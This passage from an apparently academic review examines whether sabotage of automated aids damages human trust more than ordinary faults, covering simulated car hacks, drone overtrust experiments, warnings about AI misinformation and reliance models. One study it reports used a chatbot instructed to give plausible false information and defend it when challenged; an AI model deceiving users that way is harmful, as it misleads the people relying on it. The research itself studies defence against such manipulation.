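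Twelve of the developers worked in cybersecurity, and they did no better overall than the rest. Some of them guessed that the study was about security, but most still focused on getting the code to work in the time available. One developer avoided two of the three bad suggestions because he was not sure the tool worked, not because he suspected an attack.

Neither this study nor *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) told programmers that someone had tampered with their assistant. The 2026 study did tell its 44 professional developers that it would assess the security of their code, which they wrote with and without an ordinary assistant. Only a few considered security when using the assistant, and none wrote a fully secure program either way. Many did not realise that their code was insecure, so a general reminder to take care would have given them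 little idea of what to fix.

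## Does an attacker damage trust more than a fault?

An operator who finds two false aircraft labels may learn that an enemy planted them or that a sensor was broken. The errors are the same in both cases. If people react only to the errors, research on unreliable machines should largely apply to attacks. If they also react to the cause, the experiments' results may conflict partly because participants held different beliefs about what caused the errors.

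Most studies so far cannot separate the effect of an attack from the effect of a fault. Daly's warning about information warfare lowered trust and reliance, but his comparison group did not read about any problem. Nearly all the Oxford pilots reported some distrust after the false terrain alarms, but none of them faced the same alarms from an ordinary fault. There is also little research. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems in which people and AI make decisions together, searched 9,275 papers on adversarial AI and found only nine that engaged meaningfully with human factors.

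### Why the cause might matter

One prediction is that sabotage lowers trust more than a fault does. A broken sensor that mislabels one plane in ten will probably keep making errors at about that rate, whereas an attacker can change tactics and choose which labels to falsify.

An attacker can choose which errors to cause, and this can greatly increase the loss. Suppose an aid labels 100 aircraft. A wrong label loses 100 points for each of ten important aircraft and 1 point for each of the other 90. A fault that corrupts ten labels at random corrupts, on average, one important label and nine others, for an expected loss of 109 points. An attacker who corrupts the ten important labels causes a loss of 1,000 points. The error rate is 10 per cent in both cases, but someone who learns of sabotage has much more reason to check the important labels.

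An attack might instead damage trust less than a fault, because people excuse the aid for a problem that came from outside. A design fault is part of the machine and may return, while an aid that received false data may work as well as before once the attack ends. Some of the Oxford pilots reasoned this way when they blamed the radio signal from the ground rather than the aircraft. Even so, people who still trust the machine might rely on it less, because it may still be receiving false data.

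The cause might also change what people do without changing how much they trust the aid. Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield (2014), in *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion*, reviewed research from across the social sciences and proposed a theory of suspicion towards information technology. They treat suspicion as related to distrust but distinct from it. They define suspicion as simultaneously being uncertain about some information, thinking there may be malicious intent behind it, and trying to work out what is going on.

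In Bobko and colleagues' theory, suspicion should be greatest when people think an attack is possible but cannot tell whether it has happened. A fault creates uncertainty but involves no malicious intent, while a confirmed attack may leave little uncertainty, at least about whether something is wrong. The theory also suggests that someone who distrusts a faulty aid can simply stop using it, while a suspicious person has a reason to check because they still don't know whether something is wrong. Bobko and colleagues offered these ideas as propositions for other researchers to test, so the theory is not itself evidence that the predictions are correct.

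### The Buffalo experiment

The Buffalo group's experiment addressed this question directly. Bisantz and Seong published a journal article on the work in 2001, following the 2000 conference paper *Assessment of operator trust in and utilization of automated decision aids*.

In the group's theory, operators cannot directly observe whether an aid deserves trust, so they infer it from signs such as how reliable and predictable the aid has been. Llinas and his colleagues proposed representing this with a "lens model", which compares the operator's judgement with the aid's actual trustworthiness. An attack undermines this inference because the aid's past record becomes a poor guide to its next output.

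In the experiment Daly summarised in his thesis, the researchers attributed the aid's failures to sabotage, to a hardware or software failure, or to no particular cause. They then examined how well people made decisions and which information they selected, treating the selection as a sign of trust. Comparing sabotage with a hardware or software failure shows the effect of an attacker, and the condition with no stated cause shows whether any explanation matters.

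According to Daly, the results indicated that the cause of a failure "may impact" trust in the aid and its use. He does not give the size of the effect or say whether sabotage lowered trust more than a fault did. The conference abstract reports only "some support" for the factors in the theory. Elsewhere in his thesis, Daly cites the Buffalo work for the idea that information warfare may lower trust by making information seem less reliable, but an ordinary fault could do the same. These accounts give some reason to think the cause matters, but they do not favour either prediction.

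### A ransom note and missing turn signals

Two decades later, researchers at Coventry University put people in a simulated car that suffered both an attack and a malfunction. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) reports results from 37 drivers who each took three 12-minute drives. On the motorway, the car drove itself while the driver did a word search, but the driver could take control at any time.

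On one drive, the car's displays failed to show the turn signals as it overtook another vehicle. On another, a ransom note appeared on the central screen, addressed the driver by name and demanded £200 in Bitcoin to protect the driver's personal data. The remaining drive had no failure. The car itself drove equally well on all three.

| | No failure | Missing turn signals | Ransom note |
|---|---|---|---|
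| Drivers who took control | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the word search | Not reported | 32 | 24 |

Six drivers took control when the signals were missing and nine when the ransom note appeared, a difference that was not statistically significant. After allowing for lost recordings, the rates were 19 and 27 per cent. If the two drives are treated as separate groups, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 12 percentage points fewer takeovers after the note to 29 points more. The experiment was too small to show whether the attack affected how often drivers took control.

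The difference in the word search was significant. Payre and colleagues interpret it as a loss of trust, which is possible, since a driver who distrusts the car may want to watch the road. But they measured the difference only for the first minute after each failure, when some drivers were probably still reading the ransom note or looking for the button that dismissed it. They also suggest that some drivers dealt with the screen instead of taking control.

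The trust questionnaires are inconclusive. Scores on the scale for trust in the current situation did not differ significantly between the three drives. Drivers who took control reported less trust than those who did not, which the researchers cite as evidence that the attack did more damage. But the drivers who took control may have been warier from the start.

An earlier conference paper, *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues, 2022), reported that trust fell after both failures, especially after the ransom note. The two papers appear to describe the same experiment, since both recruited 38 people and the later one cites the earlier one for what its own drivers had noticed. The 2022 result is therefore not independent support, and the results may differ because they come from different questions.

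Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the ransom note was impossible to miss and the signal failure was easy to overlook. Of the six drivers who took control after the signals failed, only one reported noticing the problem. A failure can hardly lower the trust of drivers who don't notice it, whatever its cause. The comparison would have been fairer if an equally alarming message about a software fault had filled the same screen.

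The failures also affected different things. The ransom note threatened personal data and had nothing to do with steering or braking. Most drivers let the car carry on, and Payre and colleagues argue from this that drivers saw its internet connection as separate from its ability to drive. This would fit the prediction that people excuse the part of a system that still works. However, taking control while the car is overtaking is dangerous in itself, and one driver who did so crashed about four seconds after the ransom note appeared. Some drivers may have distrusted the car but left it in control because they trusted themselves even less.

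### An unexplained detour

In a second Coventry study, *Human-Centric Impacts of Cyberattacks on Autonomous Vehicle User Interactions*, Alam, Sabaliauskaite and colleagues (2026) made the problem easier to notice. They took 50 people on three simulated rides in a driverless taxi. One ride was normal. On another, the taxi changed its route without notifying the passenger. On the third, the passenger's tablet froze and displayed a demand for payment to resume the trip.

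The researchers designed both events as attacks, but only the ransom demand looked like one. A passenger on the changed route could have blamed an attacker, a software fault or roadworks. The study therefore comes close to comparing an attack with a problem of unknown cause. After each ride, passengers gave ratings from 1 to 5:

| | Normal ride | Unexplained route change | Ransom demand |
|---|---|---|---|
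| Trust | 3.42 | 2.79 | 2.62 |
| Perceived safety | 3.78 | 2.64 | 2.29 |
| Confidence in privacy | 3.52 | 2.88 | 2.34 |
| Perceived risk | 2.57 | 3.50 | 3.71 |
| Intention to use the service | 2.98 | 2.21 | 1.92 |

The route change alone lowered trust by 0.63 points, compared with 0.80 points after the ransom demand, but the difference was not significant. Alam and colleagues infer that once something has violated trust, a more severe attack does little further damage in the short term. The result is also consistent with a small additional effect that 50 people were too few to detect.

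The ransom demand did significantly more harm to perceived safety, confidence in privacy and willingness to use the service again. Passengers might have been reacting to the attacker, or to the frozen tablet and interrupted trip, which would have been unpleasant in an ordinary software crash too. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed a ride on which a fault froze the tablet. They collected only ratings, so the study does not show whether passengers would have stopped relying on the taxi, for example by ending the ride.

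### Imagined attacks at West Point

A study from the US Military Academy at West Point provides less direct evidence about reliance because it did not measure what anyone did. In *Predicting individual differences to cyber attacks*, Pyke, Rovira and colleagues (2021) asked 142 students to imagine six situations and rate their reactions. Two situations involved an email asking for a password or other personal information, two involved ransomware, and two involved other malicious software, such as a program that moved the pointer through secret files.

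On average, students rated their trust in the technology in these situations at 1.70 out of 5, compared with 3.77 for technology generally. Pyke and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures come from different questions. More importantly here, none of the situations involved an ordinary malfunction. Students might have trusted a laptop that froze because of a faulty update just as little.

High-risk attacks made students feel worse than low-risk ones did, with average ratings of −0.96 and −0.56 on a scale from −2 (very sad) to 2 (very happy). The effect of risk on trust varied by type of attack. Higher risk lowered trust for malicious software, from 1.78 to 1.44, made almost no difference for ransomware, and slightly raised trust for deceptive emails. Emotions are therefore a poor guide even to the trust people report.

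Trust was highest for the deceptive emails, at about 1.96, compared with 1.61 for malicious software and 1.49 for ransomware. This may be because a computer that displays a deceptive email still works properly, whereas malicious software has changed the computer itself. If so, the students placed some of the blame outside the computer, which fits the second prediction. But some may have believed the emails, which would also have kept their trust higher.

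Students who correctly identified more of the attacks reported slightly less trust in the situations (a correlation of −0.19), but they tended to trust technology more in general.

### What ordinary errors do to trust

Errors with no attacker behind them also differ in how they affect trust. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people 14 images, each with an AI system's judgement. Some participants imagined themselves as military operators looking for security risks, and others as social media moderators protecting children. For most participants, the AI wrongly flagged one harmless image as dangerous. The mistake was either serious or minor, and it came at the beginning, at the end or at a random point.

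The AI was right on 13 of 14 images in all of these conditions, yet participants' trust at the end depended on when the error came and how severe it was. Freel and colleagues warn that someone could use this to manipulate users, for instance by arranging outputs so the sequence ends well.

If people lose more trust after a real attack than after a real fault, this may be because the attacker chose worse moments for the errors. People could react this way without knowing there was an attacker.

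The difference between an attack and a fault may be easier to see in how trust recovers than in how far it first falls. In *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, an ordinary failure immediately lowered drivers' trust and reliance, but both recovered fully once the automation worked again. A run of correct outputs is good evidence that a fault has gone, but weaker evidence that an attack has ended, because an attacker might supply correct outputs to win back the user's confidence. The Coventry studies measured trust soon after each drive or ride, so they do not show whether trust returns more slowly after an attack.

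### An experiment that would isolate the cause

To isolate the effect of the cause, researchers would have to show everyone the same errors and vary only whether the explanation is an attack or a fault. Participants might judge 40 radar contacts with an automated aid, answering once before they see the aid's label and again afterward. They could also spend a few points to check any label. Everyone would see the same false labels at the same moments and receive the same feedback.

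The researchers would then randomly divide participants into three groups. One would read that an enemy had falsified the labels, one that a sensor fault had made them wrong, and one that the cause was unknown. The messages would need to be equally long and alarming, and to give the same number of affected labels. Everyone would then judge another 40 contacts, again with the same true and false labels in every group.

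If *R* is the share of disagreements in which a participant switches to the aid's answer, the effect of sabotage on reliance is

(*R* after − *R* before, sabotage group) − (*R* after − *R* before, fault group)

A negative result would mean that sabotage reduced reliance more than a fault did. The same subtraction would work for trust ratings and for the number of labels people paid to check. If trust fell equally in both groups but checking rose more after news of sabotage, that would support the idea that suspicion differs from distrust.

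The explanation should also state whether the problem is over. People tend to assume that a repaired sensor will stay repaired, but they may expect an enemy to return. Half of each group could read that engineers had fixed the problem, and the other half that it might continue. If people excuse an aid for an attack from outside, then among participants who read that the problem was fixed, reliance should recover more in the sabotage group than in the fault group. Before the second set of contacts, participants could estimate how many of the next 40 labels would be false. If the groups gave the same estimate but relied on the aid differently, expected accuracy could not explain the difference.

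Such an experiment would need about 63 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, by the same calculation used for Fields's second experiment (2 × (2.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 63). Measuring reliance beforehand would reduce this number, because the analysis could remove some of the variation between people. If reliance before and after had a correlation of 0.6, about 40 people per group would be enough (63 × (1 − 0.6²) ≈ 40). Testing whether the effect of sabotage depends on whether the problem is over would take considerably more people.

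## Why people who voice suspicion still follow the aid

People's stated views of an aid have often failed to match how they used it. Three of the Oxford pilots thought the collision instructions were false but obeyed them anyway. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of people using chatbots and other AI advisers for tasks. Their paper, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, divides the path from a warning to a decision into three steps, which gives a way to find where doubt stops affecting behaviour.

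Scepticism, the first step, means recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking. It is broader than suspicion because a sceptical person need not have an attacker in mind. The next step is verification, which Blanchard and colleagues split into attempting a check and finding the error, and the last is reliance.

A warning that an aid has been attacked may not stop people from following its wrong answers. They may be no more sceptical than before, or they may be sceptical but not check. If they do check, they may miss the error. People who find a problem, or who remain unsure, may still follow the answer. People can also reject an answer without checking it.

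A warning can raise scepticism a great deal but barely change reliance, because sceptical people must still check the output, find the error and reject the output, and some fail at each step. Suppose that 30 per cent of people are sceptical of a false output, half of them check it, half of those who check find the error, and 90 per cent of those who find it reject the output. Then about 7 per cent of people reject it (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9). If a warning doubled scepticism to 60 per cent, about 14 per cent would reject it. An experiment would need roughly 310 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, so researchers who tested fewer would probably report that the warning had failed.

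Researchers seldom measure scepticism, verification and reliance together. Blanchard and colleagues list 18 studies. All of them examined reliance, six examined verification, two examined scepticism and none examined all three. So when a warning fails to change reliance, the study usually can't show at which step the warning stopped having an effect.

### Averages that only suggest a gap

A gap between suspicion and behavior means that the same person doubts an output and still follows it. Many studies report only that a warning lowered a group's average trust but not its average reliance. Suppose a warning lowers trust among only 30 people in a group of 100, and those 30 would have rejected the output anyway. Average trust falls and average reliance stays the same, even though nobody followed an output they doubted.

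*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports a result of this kind. In two experiments, 1,223 Americans read an article. Most read a misleading one, written with ChatGPT, which argued that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. Some participants first read a passage explaining that AI systems can be biased and invent facts. In the second experiment, this passage also warned that malicious actors can use AI to mislead people, the closest thing in these studies to a warning about an attack.

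Participants rated their agreement with seven statements about the economics, then their trust in AI-generated information. The passage lowered trust by about 0.4 standard deviations in both experiments but did not significantly reduce agreement with the article's claims in either.

The size of the reductions is more informative than whether they were significant. When groups are about the same size, the square roots of the published *F* statistics are proportional to the differences between the groups' averages. In the second experiment, *F* was 37.51 for the effect of the misleading article and 3.27 for the effect of the passage, so the passage removed about √(3.27/37.51), or 30 per cent, of the article's influence. The same calculation gives the other figures:

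| | Reported trust in AI | Share of the article's influence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: short disclaimer | No significant change | 10% |
| Experiment 1: passage on AI's faults | Fell | 11% |
| Experiment 2: longer passage on AI's faults | Fell | 30% |
| Experiment 2: correction of the article | No significant change | 43% |
| Experiment 2: passage and correction | Fell | 76% |

Only the last two reductions were statistically significant. Averaged over both experiments, the passage lowered agreement by about 0.16 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a tiny increase to a drop of 0.36. The passage probably affected what people said about AI more than what they believed about tax, but a modest protective effect is still plausible.

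Spearing and colleagues compared group averages, so their result does not show that the people who lost trust in AI were the ones who accepted the article. They also measured reliance by questionnaire, and someone could agree that tax cuts benefit everyone because they had always thought so rather than because of the article.

A trial with medical students looks similar but has a different explanation. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 students three cases that each fitted two diagnoses. After a student chose one, a message attributed to ChatGPT argued for the other. Half the students also saw a prominent notice that read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students changed their diagnosis 15.9 per cent of the time with the notice and 15.3 per cent without it.

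These students relied little on the AI to begin with. Their answers moved towards its advice about half as much as is typical in such experiments. Kıyak and colleagues conclude that the students already gave ChatGPT so little credit that a warning could not lower it much further. The cases were also deliberately ambiguous, so a student who switched answers had not necessarily made a mistake.

The trial does not rule out a real effect. The confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.46 to 2.59, so the true rate of switching with the notice could have been anywhere from about 8 to 32 per cent, and the notice might have halved reliance or doubled it. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60 per cent of those who saw the notice explained why they disagreed with the AI, compared with 51 per cent of the others. This difference narrowly missed significance, but it is weak evidence that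 the notice made some students think harder without changing their answers.

In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave people a stronger reason for distrust. Participants faced dilemmas such as whether to hire a friend or a better-qualified stranger, and received advice from an algorithm or a person. In the first of three experiments, the algorithm supposedly imitated impartial human advisers. When it advised that favouring the friend was acceptable, participants' answers moved about 13 points towards the friend on a 100-point scale. The same advice from a human adviser moved them 16 points, and the difference was not significant.

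In the second experiment, Krügel and colleagues told participants that nobody knew what the algorithm's advice was based on, but participants still followed it. In the third, the researchers described the algorithm as imitating convicted criminals. Its advice still influenced participants, while the same advice from a convict did not.

Participants' indifference to the convict's advice suggests that they considered criminals poor moral advisers. But it does not show that they distrusted an algorithm trained on criminals' judgements and followed it anyway. They may have assumed that the software had filtered out the worst judgements, or paid little attention to the description. In either case, they followed the algorithm without having come to doubt it.

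### Two-thirds of disagreements

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues' *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024) is also often cited as evidence of excessive trust. Participants controlled an armed drone in a simulation. They saw eight aerial photographs for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried.

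A robot introduced itself as fallible and told participants that the final decision was theirs. After they answered, it gave its opinion, which was random and contradicted them in half of the 12 rounds. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 students | 423 people online |
| Changed identification after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
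| Reversed decision about firing after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Initial accuracy | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |

UC Merced's press release *Study* (2024) reported that about two-thirds of people let the robot change their minds, but the percentages in the paper are shares of disagreements. Each participant had six disagreements with the robot, so the overall rate would be the same if everyone gave way in four of them or if two-thirds of participants gave way every time and the rest never did.

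Participants who switched to the robot's answer were not confident that it was right. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 49 out of 100 before they switched and 48 afterwards. In the second, it rose only from 50 to 54.

But participants doubted their own memory at least as much as they doubted the robot. In the second experiment, they rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. It makes sense for someone who is nearly guessing to follow a fallible adviser who seems more capable. Their mistake was to overrate the robot. Its advice was no better than a coin toss, but nothing they had heard suggested this.

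Holbrook and colleagues warned every participant that the robot was fallible, so they did not test whether the warning had any effect. Without it, people might have deferred to the robot even more often.

### The same person doubting and following

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) provide closer evidence of a true gap by recording what people did on screen. The researchers instructed a chatbot to give plausible false information and defend it if challenged, then asked 77 people to complete three tasks with it. In one task, participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert.

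Liu and colleagues grouped similar sequences of clicks, typing and pauses, and looked for those associated with accepting the false information. In one such pattern, nine people in the survival task paused for a long time, wrote and rewrote questions to the chatbot, and eventually adopted its answers. One asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported explaining their disagreement to the chatbot and said that "it convinced me".

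These people noticed a possible problem and tried to resolve it, but their check failed because they questioned the same source they doubted. Some may no longer have doubted the ranking by the time they accepted it, so this is more a failure of verification than a case of knowingly following a bad answer. The pattern depends on how the researchers interpreted pauses and keystrokes, although participants' descriptions of their strategies support it.

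The three Oxford pilots are a clearer example because they still believed the instructions were false when they obeyed them. In Fields's first experiment, by contrast, all three operators who suspected a label checked it.

Another gap appears when people describe their own reliance. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, showed 295 people 80 faces and asked whether each was real or AI-generated. Beside each face was a prediction, supposedly from an AI system or from other people. Participants did not know that half the predictions were wrong. At the end, they reported how much they had used the predictions.

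Someone who ignored predictions that were right half the time would still match about 40 of the 80, however good their own judgement was. Following a prediction instead of judging alone adds half a match on average. The number of matches above 40 therefore gives a rough estimate of how often people followed the predictions:

| What participants said | Matches out of 80 | Estimated share of predictions followed | Accuracy |
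|---|---|---|---|
| Always used them | 49.7 | 24% | 62% |
| Sometimes used them | 47.9 | 20% | 67% |
| Did not use them | 43.5 | 9% | 70% |

People who said they had not used the predictions seem to have followed a few of them, perhaps without realising it. The mismatch was larger among those who said they always used the predictions, who followed only about a quarter of them. Pearson and colleagues suggest that some misremembered, though the option these participants chose referred to using the guidance "to help them decide", which could include considering a prediction and rejecting it.

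Pearson and colleagues also conclude that participants used the guidance strategically, because they agreed with 30.3 of the 40 correct predictions and only 17.3 of the 40 wrong ones. Most of that difference would have appeared without any guidance. In an earlier study, people who judged such faces unaided were right 67 per cent of the time. At that rate, their answers would have matched about 27 of the correct predictions and 13 of the wrong ones. The guidance therefore pulled people towards wrong answers about as strongly as towards right ones, which explains why their overall accuracy, 66 per cent, was no better than that of people without it.

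### Checking takes effort

Perhaps people doubt an output but decide that checking it is too much trouble. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that made checking easier. Blanchard and colleagues describe a large experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a chatbot's answers came with or without explanations and links to sources. Explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones. Explanations and sources both make an answer look more authoritative, but only sources give the reader something to check it against.

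The study of compromised agents by Li and colleagues fits this explanation, since an interrupting alert helped people notice invented citations much more than altered fares. But neither study measured how much effort people thought a check would take. Opening a source can also reveal immediately that an answer is wrong, so easier checks may help simply because they are more likely to expose the error.

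Effort also can't fully explain why the nine people who questioned Liu and colleagues' chatbot didn't check its answers elsewhere. They spent time writing follow-up questions when a search engine was available in the same window and might have taken no longer. They may have asked the chatbot because they were already talking to it, or because they expected it to know the answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the effort of checking, time pressure and weak motivation may all have contributed, but they tested none of these.

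### Workload crowds checking out

A busy person may have no attention left for a check that would otherwise be easy. Biros, Daly and Gunsch examined this in a 2004 journal article on task load and the detection of deception. In Daly's thesis, a warning lowered the share of recommendations that participants accepted by 40 percentage points when they had few aircraft to manage, but by only 22 points when they had more.

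Daly's results show that workload increases reliance on the aid after a warning. This is consistent with busy people keeping their doubts but having less opportunity to act on them. Rejecting a recommendation also meant extra work, which was a greater burden for operators with more aircraft. Daly gave participants a way to override the aid but no way to check it, so his results don't show that workload increases reliance by preventing verification.

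A heavy workload can make people more likely to follow an aid they doubt, but they can also do so without one. Spearing and colleagues let participants read the misleading article at their own pace, and the warning about AI still had little effect on how much they agreed with it. Fields also found no change in confidence when he reduced the number of aircraft.

### Nothing better is available

People can doubt an aid's output without knowing the right answer. In Fields's second experiment, an officer who distrusted a label had no other way to identify the plane. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look at the marked photograph again. Those who kept their original answer when the robot disagreed had been more confident at the start, averaging about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who switched.

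Spearing and colleagues' second experiment also supports this explanation. A warning about AI removed perhaps 30 per cent of the article's influence, and adding a short correction increased that to about 76 per cent. The correction told readers that much of the evidence was wrong and gave them some arguments against the policy, so they no longer had to find the flaws themselves. However, it also told them directly that the article was misleading, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of having an alternative from the effect of a specific warning.

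In a follow-up to the study of criminals' advice, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that people accepted a chatbot's moral advice as readily without reasons as with them, and that the same was true when the advice supposedly came from a moral adviser. They suggest that any advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, people might follow an adviser they don't much believe in because they are glad to have the matter settled.

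The three Oxford pilots had other sources of information and still obeyed the aid, so having an alternative does not guarantee that people will use it. People also don't always defer when they lack a clear answer. Kıyak and colleagues' cases had no obvious solution, yet the students rejected the AI's advice about 85 per cent of the time.

### General doubt does not attach to a particular output

Someone may sincerely believe that an aid is unreliable and still find no reason to reject a particular output. Suppose a warning raises a person's estimate of the aid's error rate from 5 to 20 per cent. They trust the aid much less, but by their estimate each output is still 80 per cent likely to be right. They can only choose to fire or hold fire, so if they cannot tell which outputs are false, they may follow all of them without contradicting themselves.

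If this explanation is right, telling people *where* an aid fails should help more than reminding them that it can fail. Blanchard and colleagues cite a supporting experiment by Cabrera and colleagues. In three tasks, describing the kinds of case in which an AI system tended to go wrong improved people's detection of errors and their reliance on the system.

Even extensive general education about AI may not stop people from following bad advice. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, diagnosed fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions containing planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received sound ones. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped them resist some of the errors, but it did not stop the errors from lowering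 their scores.

General doubt does sometimes reduce the influence of particular claims, which counts against this explanation. Spearing and colleagues cite experiments from *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024) in which exposing a source's conflict of interest or poor record reduced reliance on its misinformation. In those experiments, people learned about the source after reading the claim, so they knew exactly which claim to reconsider. The stories were also about everyday events, such as why a restaurant had closed, and readers could easily imagine other explanations.

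Vicente and Matute's general warning also led people to accept a biased AI's advice less often in one of two experiments, in a task they could judge by eye.

When people can't judge the output, a general warning may make them doubt all of it. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment with 400 people in which Bo and colleagues tested a permanent disclaimer and two other ways of discouraging people from relying too much on a language model. All three reduced acceptance of wrong advice in at least some cases, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* similarly describes earlier research in which warnings about misleading media seldom eliminated its influence and sometimes produced general scepticism. So people can come to doubt particular outputs, but they often doubt sound ones too.

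### Questionnaires invite people to sound cautious

The gap between what people say and what they do may also come partly from how trust is measured. A participant who has just read a page about the faults of AI can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear about trust. Saying "I am sceptical" takes no effort and sounds more responsible than admitting to following a machine without thinking.

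One participant in *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Nobody who received a robot's advice mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as preferring fewer deaths. Those may have been their real reasons, but someone swayed by the advice could sincerely say the same thing, so these comments are weak evidence that the robot had no influence.

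Two findings count against this explanation. Spearing and colleagues also gave some participants a passage praising the reliability of AI. If people were merely repeating what they had read, this passage should have raised their reported trust, but it did not. In Pearson and colleagues' experiment, the main mismatch between reports and behaviour came from people who seemed to overstate how much they had used the guidance. People trying to sound cautious would have understated it.

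Questionnaire answers can also predict behaviour. Participants who rated Holbrook and colleagues' robot as more intelligent were more likely to give way when it disagreed with them. Behaviour in an experiment can also be as artificial as an answer on a form. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* cites a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in research. Such people might distrust the robot as much as they say and still follow it.

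Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by asking participants to estimate the chance that each output is false before they act on it, and paying them for accuracy. Payment would give participants less reason to exaggerate their caution, so someone who put the chance at 70 per cent and still followed the output would show a real gap between suspicion and action. Since the question itself might make people suspicious, a second group would need to make the same decisions without being asked.

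## How far should reliance fall after a warning?

Someone who keeps following an aid after learning it was attacked may be right to do so, because the aid may still be more accurate than they are. Whether they rely on it too much depends on their alternatives and on how harmful each mistake would be.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a benchmark for how much people should rely on an aid. They define reliance as how often a person sides with the aid when the two disagree, and the appropriate level as the one that gives the highest expected payoff, given what the person could have known at the time. They argue that the usual definition of appropriate reliance among researchers, accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, leads to contradictions. For example, people using an aid may make more mistakes than the aid would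 alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, even though most of those mistakes may come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they rely on it too much.

### When following the aid is still best

Suppose an operator has to label aircraft as friendly or hostile. The aid is right 90 per cent of the time, and the operator alone is right 75 per cent of the time. An attacker then reverses a share *s* of the aid's outputs, chosen at random. Reversing a correct output makes it wrong, and reversing a wrong one makes it correct, so the aid's accuracy becomes

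0.9(1 − *s*) + 0.1*s* = 0.9 − 0.8*s*

If the attacker reverses 10 per cent of outputs, the aid is still right 82 per cent of the time. If the attacker reverses 30 per cent, its accuracy falls to 66 per cent. The aid and the operator are equally accurate when *s*, the share of outputs reversed, is about 0.19. Below that, the operator does better to follow the aid than to judge alone.

After a warning, operators often don't know whether the attack succeeded. If there is an even chance that the attacker has reversed 30 per cent of the outputs, the aid's expected accuracy is 78 per cent, so following it is still more accurate than judging alone. An operator who reads that the threat has been neutralised, as in Fields's first experiment, might put the chance of a successful attack at one in ten, which gives an expected accuracy of 87.6 per cent.

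By Guo and colleagues' benchmark, the right level of reliance is 100 per cent both before and after such a warning if the operator has nothing else to go on. In that case, people whose reliance did not change in an experiment would be behaving sensibly.

The answer changes if the operator finds some aircraft easier to identify than others. Suppose the operator is right 85 per cent of the time on the easier half and 65 per cent on the harder half, which still averages 75 per cent. Before the warning, the aid is more accurate than the operator on both halves. Once the aid's expected accuracy falls to 78 per cent, the operator should rely on their own judgement for the easier half and on the aid for the harder half, which would make them right 81.5 per cent of the time. If the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's within each half, the operator would side with the aid in about 58 per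 cent of disagreements.

An operator must also doubt the right outputs, not just the right number of them. One who sided with the aid in a random 58 per cent of disagreements would be right only 76.7 per cent of the time, which is worse than following it every time. Guo and colleagues call the loss from doubting the wrong outputs discrimination loss. They separate it from reliance loss, which comes from doubting too many or too few.

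### Adding a check

Now suppose that the operator loses 100 points for each error and can give up 15 points for a check that always reveals the truth. Before the warning, following the aid loses 10 points per output on average, which is less than checking every output would lose. After the warning, following it loses 22 points, so checking is better. Judging alone would lose 25 points. The operator should therefore verify more, but has no reason to abandon the aid.

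An operator who first makes their own judgement can do better still by checking only when the aid disagrees. The table shows the average loss per output, assuming that the operator's errors are unrelated to the aid's:

| | No attack | Even chance that 30% are reversed | 30% certainly reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the aid | 10 | 22 | 34 |
| Judge alone | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Check every output | 15 | 15 | 15 |
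| Check only disagreements | 7 | 10.9 | 14.8 |

Checking only disagreements is the best of these policies in every column. An operator who already worked this way should keep the same rule after the warning. They would check only slightly more outputs, 36 per 100 instead of 30, and a small experiment would probably miss the difference.

### What changes the answer

Real checks miss some errors. After the warning, checking every output is better than following the aid only if the check catches more than 68 per cent (15/22) of errors. Participants in the Duke drone experiments identified 78 per cent of hacked drones, which would be enough. More thorough checks also take more effort. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes that a quick check finds the obvious errors, while a deeper one may require redoing the work or consulting an expert.

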